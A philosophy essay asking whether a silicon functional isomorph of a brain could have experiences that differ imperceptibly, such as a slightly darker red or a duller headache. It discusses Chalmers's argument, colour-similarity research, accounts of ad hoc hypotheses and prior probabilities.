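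The argument applies to a difference of one shade as much as to an inversion. It is less of a problem for Chalmers, who relies on basic laws and doesn't expect an ordinary explanation of qualia. Beaton agrees that someone who accepts undetectable inversion ought to take this position. But Chalmers can't use Beaton's argument against someone who believes in small differences, because that person can also appeal to basic laws. The two disagree about which laws hold, and Beaton's argument doesn't show which of them is right.

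### Differences between people that researchers can study

Slight differences in experience are a legitimate scientific subject when the people who have them are not isomorphs. Block argued in *Sexism, Racism, Ageism, and the Nature of Consciousness* (1999) that people with normal colour vision have "shifted spectra", meaning that their colour experiences differ somewhat but are not inverted relative to one another. For example, the pigment that responds to long wavelengths comes in two common versions, with peak sensitivities a few nanometres apart. When two people disagree about which light is purely green, as Hurvich's subjects did, Block sees no good reason to call either of them abnormal.

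In one test of such differences, people mix red and green light until the mixture looks the same as a yellow light. People with different cone pigments choose different proportions. Since they only have to say when two patches look alike, differences in how they use colour words don't matter. But the test shows only which lights look alike to someone, not *how* they look, so two people who chose the same mixture might still experience different yellows.

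A newer method compares whole patterns of similarity. Genji Kawakita and colleagues, in *Is my "red" your "red"?* (2025), collected judgements of how similar 93 colours look, which form 4,278 pairs. They divided the participants into groups and pooled each group's judgements. They then used a computer to match one group's colours to another's without labels identifying the colours.

A case with three colours shows how this can work. Suppose one group puts red and orange 2 units apart, orange and blue 6, and red and blue 7. Another group's colours are labelled only *x*, *y* and *z*, with *x* and *y* 2 units apart, *y* and *z* 6, and *x* and *z* 7. The only mapping that preserves all three distances pairs *x* with red, *y* with orange and *z* with blue. With 93 colours, the computer looks for the mapping that distorts the distances least. When both groups had typical colour vision, it matched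 red with red, green with green and so on. It couldn't match colour-blind participants' colours with those of the others in this way.

This is good evidence that people with typical vision share a pattern of colour similarities and that colour-blind people have a different one. It is weaker evidence about any one person, because the matching was between groups and averaging may hide individual peculiarities. The method also cannot detect the kind of difference Kim thought functional roles leave out. If every colour looked one shade darker to the second group, but the distances between colours were unchanged, the result would be the same.

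Similarity ratings can't distinguish a person from her silicon isomorph, since both would rate every pair of colours alike. Even if silicon darkened only the experiences of red, and so changed how similar some experiences were to each other, the isomorph would still give the same ratings as the person. Experiments that ask people to match lights or name colours also rely on judgements, so they can't detect a difference that can't affect judgement.

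### Support from a well-confirmed theory

Scientists accept some claims they can't check directly. Cosmologists believe there are galaxies so distant that their light will never reach Earth, because theories that fit the visible galaxies imply that there are more beyond. Perhaps a theory of consciousness could fit the evidence from human beings well enough that we should also believe what it implies about silicon.

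Such a theory need not begin with perfect measurements. *AI and Consciousness* describes a strategy that Tim Bayne, Nicholas Shea and others modelled partly on the history of the thermometer. The first makers of thermometers had no accurate instrument to check them against and no good theory of temperature. They began with what felt hot or cold, noticed that fluids expanded when things felt hotter, and used the expansion to correct judgments based on feeling, which can mislead. Lukewarm water, for example, feels cold to a hand that has just been in hot water. Scientists repeatedly checked one measure against another until they had both good thermometers and a good theory. Researchers might do the same with reports, brain activity and forms of learning that seem to require consciousness.

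When researchers disturb the brain with a magnetic pulse, the electrical response is generally more complex in people who are awake or dreaming than in people in a coma. This gives integrated information theory some support without anyone having to describe an experience at the moment of measurement. But researchers relied on reports and behaviour to establish who was awake or had been dreaming. Phillips is sceptical that treating consciousness as a natural kind, like water or gold, avoids this dependence.

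If the strategy worked, it could detect differences in experience too small for the subject to notice. A thermometer can distinguish temperatures that feel the same to the hand, and a good enough measure of colour experience might likewise distinguish two experiences of red that the subject can't tell apart. That would improve on the argument about paint chips, which shows that some pair of experiences differs but doesn't show which pair.

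Isomorphs raise a further difficulty. Suppose neuroscientists find a quantity in the visual cortex that predicts how dark a red looks, to a hundredth of a shade. If the quantity is part of the functional organization, it has the same value in a silicon isomorph. If it depends on something particular to neurons, such as the concentration of a chemical, it may have a different value in the isomorph or none. But then researchers face Papineau's problem about roles and materials. The chemical and its effects on other neurons go together in human beings, so no human report shows whether the darkness depends on the chemical or on its effects.

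Early thermometers posed a similar problem because different fluids expand in different patterns, but scientists could use temperature's many other effects to decide which fluid to trust. The copy's darker red has no effect on anything the copy says or does. So a theory on which experience depends only on organization and a theory on which the chemical also adjusts it slightly could fit every human report equally well. The evidence would then leave the odds between them unchanged, as with the switch.

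Indirect support is still possible, because theories also differ in simplicity. Suppose the law that mentions the chemical were short and exact, while every attempt to state a law in terms of organization alone turned out long and full of exceptions. It would then be reasonable to prefer the first law and accept what it implied about silicon, even if it implied a slightly darker red that nobody could ever notice.

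## Whether positing small differences is ad hoc

Nobody has yet found a law that links experience to a brain's chemistry more simply than to its organization. So someone who thinks that red might look slightly darker to a silicon brain faces another complaint, that she posits exactly as much difference as Chalmers's argument fails to rule out. Her belief seems designed to avoid the argument, and philosophers often call such beliefs *ad hoc*. They disagree about what is wrong with ad hoc hypotheses, and the complaint is much more damaging on some accounts than on others.

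### What makes a hypothesis ad hoc

Votsis, in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, starts from the dictionary definition of "ad hoc" as made or done "for a particular purpose only". In science, the purpose is usually to save a theory from an awkward result, and there is often nothing wrong with that. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each proposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it. Astronomers found that planet, Neptune, in 1846. Schindler, in *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, sees no evidence that scientists considered the proposal ad hoc even before the discovery.

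The usual example of a bad case is the Lorentz-FitzGerald contraction. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light travels through a medium called the ether, and Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it. They split a beam of light in two, sent the halves along perpendicular paths and reflected them back. The half that travelled along the Earth's direction of motion should have taken slightly longer, but the two always arrived together. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz suggested that an object moving through the ether at speed *v* shrinks in its direction of travel to

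√(1 − *v*²/*c*²)

of its length at rest, where *c* is the speed of light. At the Earth's orbital speed of 30 kilometres per second, this would shorten the whole planet by about 6 centimetres. It would also shorten Michelson and Morley's apparatus by exactly enough to hide the delay. Einstein called this way of dealing with the result ad hoc, and Lorentz himself admitted that inventing a special hypothesis for each new experiment was somewhat artificial.

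Karl Popper objected to such hypotheses because nobody could test them independently of the results they were meant to explain. But Adolf Grünbaum pointed out in 1959 that if the contraction hypothesis were true, an experiment sensitive to changes in the apparatus's speed would detect the ether. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had done that experiment and found no sign of it, so the hypothesis was testable and false, and Popper conceded the point.

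Imre Lakatos, a critic and follower of Popper, judged whole series of theories. In Lakatos's *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* (1968), a change to a theory is progressive if the new version predicts more than the old one and some of the extra predictions come true. It is degenerating if it merely redescribes the awkward result so that it no longer conflicts with the theory. Schindler lists three senses of "ad hoc" that Lakatos distinguished:

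1. the hypothesis makes no new predictions;
2. it makes new predictions, but no evidence confirms them;
3. it is not part of the research programme's "positive heuristic".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* explains that the positive heuristic is a set of hints about how to develop a theory when it runs into difficulties. Newtonian astronomers knew to look for another body when a planet strayed from its predicted orbit, so the Neptune hypothesis is not ad hoc in the third sense.

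Jarrett Leplin gave a much stricter definition in 1975, with about a dozen conditions that a hypothesis must meet to be ad hoc. The hypothesis must have no support apart from the result that prompted it, no use elsewhere and no backing from other theories. The theory it saves must also face other, connected problems, which suggest that something deeper is wrong. Schindler objects that a patch could be ad hoc even if the theory had only one problem.

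On Schindler's own account, a hypothesis introduced to save a theory from data is ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background theories give a good reason to believe it. Newton's theory explains how an unseen planet would disturb Uranus, but nothing in the theory of the ether explained why matter should shrink. Lorentz tried to explain the shrinking by supposing that motion changes the forces between molecules as it changes electrical forces, but he admitted that he had no good grounds for this. More evidence would not have made the hypothesis less ad hoc. Physicists have found the particle that the Higgs mechanism predicts, but Schindler sees no sign that they now find the mechanism's unexplained features any less ad hoc.

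Smid (2022), in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, notes that Schindler's account covers only attempts to save a theory from conflicting data, whereas philosophers mostly face other kinds of problem. Smid calls a solution ad hoc if it doesn't explain how the problem arose, or if nothing explains why the solution works, provided it is reasonable to ask for these explanations. For example, in August 1951 at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. Someone who holds that all bread nourishes could reply that all bread nourishes *except* the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit that month. This removes the conflict but explains nothing. A better reply is that the bread contained ergot, a poisonous fungus, and that poisoned bread does not nourish.

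Einstein's theory of relativity later kept the contraction but explained it instead by how observers in relative motion measure lengths. A hypothesis can therefore be ad hoc when first proposed and still turn out to be roughly right.

### What Chalmers objects to

In his 1995 paper, Chalmers says it would seem "quite arbitrary" for isomorphs to be able to differ slightly but no more than that. He calls the view that isomorphs might differ in experiences they aren't attending to "theoretically unsatisfying in the extreme". He means that these hypotheses are implausible from the start. He never uses the words "ad hoc", and he doesn't accuse anyone of inventing the hypotheses to save a theory.

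It is easy to run together several complaints of this sort. Suppose a detective is investigating a burglary and knows only that the burglar was tall. Her hypothesis could be:

- *arbitrary*, if she says that the burglar is exactly 187 centimetres tall;
- *unparsimonious*, if she says that there were two burglars when one could have done it all;
- *unmotivated*, if she says that the burglar plays the cello;
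- *ad hoc*, if she has always suspected the butler and responds to his alibi by proposing a secret tunnel.

Any of these hypotheses might be true, and one hypothesis can have several of the faults. But only the tunnel hypothesis requires the detective to already hold a view she wants to protect.

In his paper, Chalmers raises small differences himself while listing the gaps in his argument, not to protect a theory. He can accept that the argument fails to rule them out without believing that they exist. The charge of being ad hoc applies better to an imaginary identity theorist who expects silicon to change the look of red drastically. After hearing about the switch, she agrees that an attentive person could not miss a drastic change, and she retreats to saying that silicon does change how red looks, but never by enough for anyone to notice.

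This retreat resembles the contraction hypothesis, on which the apparatus shrinks by just the amount needed to hide the ether. It also resembles the bare exception for the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit, since it amounts to saying that the material affects experience except where someone ought to notice. But a person with no previous opinion about silicon is not saving a theory if she concludes from Chalmers's argument only that any difference is probably small, though she might be wrong.

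### The argument in steps

Chalmers gives his reasons for rejecting mild inversion in a few sentences. With the steps filled in, they run roughly as follows:

1. An attentive person could hardly miss a significant change in her experience, so isomorphs probably don't differ noticeably.
2. If isomorphs differ at all, their differences therefore stay within the range that the subject's judgements would miss anyway.
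3. A law that allows differences up to such a limit, and none beyond it, needs a reason for the limit.
4. Nobody knows of such a reason.
5. So isomorphs probably don't differ at all.

Schwitzgebel and van Heuveln and colleagues reject the argument's starting point, that it is absurd for a large change in experience to go unnoticed. If they are right, the argument fails, but this doesn't help someone who believes *only* in small differences. She would no longer have any reason to think that silicon darkens red by a shade rather than turning it into blue. Like Chalmers, she needs the claim that a large change would be noticed, so she can't easily attack it.

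### Whether the limit belongs to the hypothesis

The step about a limit is weaker because it treats a limit on what the argument can exclude as part of a law of nature. Physicists have shown that any mass a photon has is below a certain tiny value, but nobody infers that a law might allow photons any mass up to that value. The value depends on the experiments' sensitivity, and better experiments would lower it. Similarly, the limit of between one and ten noticing thresholds depends on how much of a brain one can exchange at a time in the thought experiment.

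Someone who thinks that silicon darkens red slightly can therefore believe that the material has some definite effect on experience, and infer from the argument that the effect is small. She need not believe in a law with a cut-off. Chalmers asks why the world should be such that "a small inversion is possible but nothing more". She can answer that a law with a small effect needs no extra clause to rule out a larger one. Similarly, the Moon's gravity is weak because the Moon has little mass, and no further law prevents it from being stronger.

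This is a good answer to the charge that she has invented a peculiar kind of law, but it leaves a coincidence unexplained. The noticing threshold depends on the wiring and noise of a person's visual system, and it would be odd if silicon's effect on experience happened to fall below it. Thresholds also vary between people, and training can lower them. If silicon darkens red by a fixed amount *D* that is below most people's threshold but above a dye expert's, then an expert with the switch in her head would fail to notice a change she should be able to notice, and Chalmers's complaint would apply to her in full.

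So a fixed *D* has to be smaller than the threshold of the most discriminating subject who could have such a switch. If the best human observers can detect a difference one-fifth of the average person's threshold, *D* must be below a fifth of that threshold. If other creatures could discriminate colours ten times more finely than those observers, *D* must be below a fiftieth. Nothing suggests that this series has a natural end, which gives us reason to keep lowering *D* towards zero. Believers in a fixed difference can avoid this only by claiming that there is a limit to how finely any creature could discriminate colours.

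### Whether experience varies completely or not at all

Chalmers supports his demand for a reason with the general expectation that experiences should be "invertible across the board, or not invertible at all". The word "invertible" makes this sound more compelling than it is. Inverting colours means exchanging them, and it is hard to see what it would mean to exchange red and blue slightly. But if a copy's red is just a shade darker, no colours have been exchanged, and a small change in a quantity such as darkness is at least as natural as a large one.

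In many other parts of science, one factor fixes most of a result and another adjusts it slightly. For example, an atom's chemical behaviour depends almost entirely on its electric charges, but extra neutrons in the nucleus change it slightly. Heavy water, whose hydrogen atoms each contain an extra neutron, boils at about 101.4°C instead of 100°C. Chemists can explain why the difference is small, since neutrons add mass without adding charge. So the general expectation is false, but the example also supports Chalmers's demand for a reason.

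Chalmers's own view of organizational invariance makes a small departure from it easier to accept. He doesn't think the principle is a basic law. It concerns complex systems, and he hopes for a more fundamental theory from which it would follow. Laws about complex systems often follow from more basic ones only approximately. According to Kepler's laws, for example, each planet moves around the Sun in an ellipse, but Newton's theory implies that the planets also pull slightly on one another. Their orbits are nearly elliptical because the Sun is about a thousand times as heavy as Jupiter, the heaviest planet. If organizational invariance also follows from a deeper theory, it might be a very good approximation that fails slightly in some cases.

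This seems to be the best argument for taking small differences seriously, but it doesn't establish that they exist, because a derived law can also be exact. Chalmers has suggested that the basic laws connect experience with information, understood so abstractly that the material carrying it makes no difference. On that theory, isomorphs would have exactly the same experiences. Someone who expects an approximation still has to find something that keeps the departures small, as the Sun's great mass does.

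### A law about precision

One possible reason is that organization determines experience only as precisely as the system can discriminate, and the material determines the rest. Similarly, a grid reference that gives a position to the nearest hundred metres leaves open where in that square a house stands. On this proposal, a person's organization determines that she sees a fairly dark red, to within about the finest difference she could detect, and the material of her brain determines the exact shade. A silicon copy might then see a different shade from the same narrow range.

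The proposal gives the kind of reason that Chalmers says is missing. It explains why the differences stay below the threshold without mentioning the threshold in the law. It also covers the expert in dyes, since discriminating more finely requires a more detailed organization, which leaves less for the material to determine.

The proposal that organization fixes a range of experiences, and the material fixes which one occurs, also has problems. If organization fixes only a range, it is simpler to suppose that the experience itself is no more precise than that. The material would then have nothing to settle, and the person and her copy would have equally inexact experiences of the same range of reds. The proposal also requires organization to fix more than the structure of experience. The structure can stay the same when colours are inverted, so a law on which organization fixes only the structure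 and the material fixes everything else would allow large differences as well as small ones.

Chalmers rejects the idea that isomorphs might differ only in unattended experience, because organization would then fix the colours at the centre of someone's attention but not those at the edge. He asks whether a green at the edge that ought to be red would change back to red when she attended to it. This objection is strong, because the law would have to treat attended and unattended experience differently, and the colour would have to change back just in time to escape notice. A slight darkening of everything she sees requires no such timing.

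But the proposal about precision brings back a milder version of the flip. People discriminate colours less finely at the edge of vision, so the material would determine more of the experience there. As the copy turned to look at a red flag, the possible difference between its experience and the person's would shrink from considerable to slight. Someone can avoid this by returning to a fixed difference, but then she loses the explanation of why the difference is so small.

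### Whether the retreat is ad hoc

When the identity theorist retreats from drastic differences to slight ones, her new claim makes no prediction that anyone could check, so it is ad hoc by Popper's standard and in Lakatos's sense of making no new predictions. This doesn't help much in choosing between her view and Chalmers's, because organizational invariance makes the same predictions about what isomorphs will say or do. Nor has the retreat made her theory less testable, since her original claim about drastic differences was no easier to test.

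Schindler's question about theoretical reasons is more useful if we extend it from data to thought experiments. The identity theorist might say that she has an excellent reason, because she can deduce her conclusion from her theory and the claim about noticing. But a defender of the ether could have argued in the same way that, since there is an ether and the apparatus registered no delay, something must be hiding the delay. In each case, one of the premises is the problem the hypothesis is supposed to solve.

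The astronomers who proposed Neptune also reasoned from the problem, but they could use Newton's theory to calculate how a planet of a certain mass and position would disturb Uranus. The identity theory gives us no comparable way to work out how silicon would change an experience of red. Smid argues more generally that a solution can be deduced and still be ad hoc, since a good solution has to explain something.

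Another reason the retreat does badly by Smid's standard is that the small size of the change doesn't explain why the woman with the switch reports no change. She would have reported none even if red had turned into blue. Making the change small only makes her report seem less of a problem for the theory.

Smid allows that some demands for explanation are unreasonable, and he interprets Penelope Maddy's defence of the standard axioms of set theory as rejecting one such demand. Maddy holds that mathematicians need not derive the axioms from a prior idea of what a set is, because it is enough that the axioms are simple, powerful and, as far as anyone knows, free of contradiction. A believer in small differences could likewise say that basic laws about experience have no explanation, and Chalmers accepts basic laws too. But Maddy's defence relies on the axioms being simple and powerful. A law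 that adds a slight effect of the material is less simple than one that doesn't, and it explains nothing more.

The same consideration weakens an appeal to ad hoc hypotheses that turned out well. Schindler describes how Max Planck introduced the idea that energy comes in fixed packets to account for the radiation of hot bodies. Planck was not happy with the idea, and physicists took decades to find a theory that gave good reasons for it. Schindler concludes that ad hoc hypotheses are acceptable when no better hypothesis fits the facts. Planck's hypothesis fitted measurements that physicists couldn't otherwise explain, but organizational invariance already fits every report that anyone could make about a silicon copy, so positing small differences isn't needed to explain any of those reports.

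The identity theorist's retreat is therefore ad hoc, at least until she can explain why the effect of silicon is small. This criticism is about how she reached her view, so it doesn't apply to someone who expects slight differences because she thinks laws about complex systems are usually approximate. Such a person would expect them even if nobody had thought of the switch.

### How much depends on prior probabilities

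Someone who isn't trying to save a theory still has to decide how likely small differences are. Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that she starts out 50 percent confident that isomorphs never differ in experience, 5 percent that they differ only slightly and 45 percent that they differ noticeably. Because of the circuit-switching argument, she then divides the weight on noticeable differences by twenty, which leaves weights of 50, 5 and 2.25. Rescaled to total 100 percent, these become about 87, 9 and 4 percent.

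Chalmers's argument has nearly doubled the probability of slight differences by ruling out most of the alternatives. But it has raised the probability of exact invariance by the same factor, so invariance is still ten times as likely as slight differences. Whatever makes slight differences improbable must therefore already be reflected in the 5 percent she gave them at the start.

She could have reached that figure in several ways. Suppose that red and blue are 100 noticing thresholds apart, and that she spreads her 50 percent for "some difference" evenly over all sizes up to 100 thresholds. Differences of less than ten thresholds then get a tenth of the 50 percent, or 5 percent. If only differences below one threshold count as slight, they get a hundredth of it, or 0.5 percent. But she might instead consider each tenfold range equally likely, from a thousandth of a threshold up to a hundred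 thresholds. Three of the five ranges lie below one threshold, so slight differences get three fifths of the 50 percent, or 30 percent.

| How she spreads the 50 percent | Slight means below | Before: none, slight, noticeable | After: none, slight, noticeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly over sizes | 10 thresholds | 50, 5, 45 | 87, 9, 4 |
| Evenly over sizes | 1 threshold | 50, 0.5, 49.5 | 94, 1, 5 |
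| Evenly over powers of ten | 1 threshold | 50, 30, 20 | 62, 37, 1 |

Chalmers's feeling that a small difference would be arbitrary fits the even spread over sizes, on which an unknown effect would be unlikely to be so small. The spread over powers of ten suits someone who thinks the material makes a correction of unknown size. Physicists have learned to take such corrections seriously. For decades they treated neutrinos as massless, until experiments showed that neutrinos have mass, though less than a millionth of an electron's. Physicists still have no agreed explanation of why the mass is so small, but they accept it because of the experiments. No experiment could give similar support for the copy's darker red.

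The 50 percent for exact invariance also needs support, which comes mainly from simplicity. Shiller thinks parsimony is usually a fairly weak reason to deny that people have qualia they can't introspect. He is discussing additional qualia, whereas small differences would complicate the laws. Simplicity has arguably been a better guide to laws than to how many things exist. Even so, someone who shares his attitude might give exact invariance only 20 percent and spread the other 80 over powers of ten. After the same twentyfold discount, she would put slight differences at about 69 percent. It is hard to show that she is mistaken, though she has no positive evidence that the material matters at all.

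### Whether slight differences would matter

In 1995, Chalmers also offered the fallback that any remaining differences would be "so slight as to be uninteresting". That is true for some purposes. If the only question is whether a silicon copy of a person would be conscious, it doesn't matter whether the copy sees red as slightly darker than the person does. A copy watching a game would still see the uniforms, hear the crowd and have a headache.

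For the philosophical theories, however, even the slightest difference matters. A difference of one shade would refute functionalism about qualia just as a swap of red and blue would. Chalmers defends a weaker position, but he also concludes that a brain's biochemistry matters to experience only insofar as it helps determine functional organization. If silicon made the experience of red even slightly darker, this conclusion would be false, and a complete theory of experience would have to mention what brains are made of. An approximate version of his principle could survive, but organization would not fully determine experience.

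It would also be wrong to call a difference uninteresting just because nobody can notice it. As Shiller says, qualia that introspection misses need not be less vivid or substantial than others. The difference between agony and a mild ache would matter enormously even if, because of some peculiarity of the brain, the sufferer's judgements didn't reflect it. So Chalmers's remark has to rest on the size of the difference, which makes it more plausible for a difference of a fraction of a threshold than for one of ten thresholds.

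Slight differences seem most likely to matter in the case of pain. Suppose the copy's headache is duller than the person's, but by too little for either to detect. The copy complains just as much, takes the same painkillers and is just as distracted from the game. If a headache is bad because it disrupts what someone is doing and makes her want it to stop, the two headaches are equally bad. If it is bad because of how it feels, the copy's is slightly less bad.

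Such differences could add up over many headaches. If silicon dulled every headache by 1 percent, and the badness of a headache were proportional to its intensity, then 100,000 headaches in silicon copies would be as bad as 99,000 in people. This would rarely change which of two actions was better unless the choice was already very close. Without a theory that predicts whether silicon dulls or sharpens pain, nobody would know which way to correct for it.
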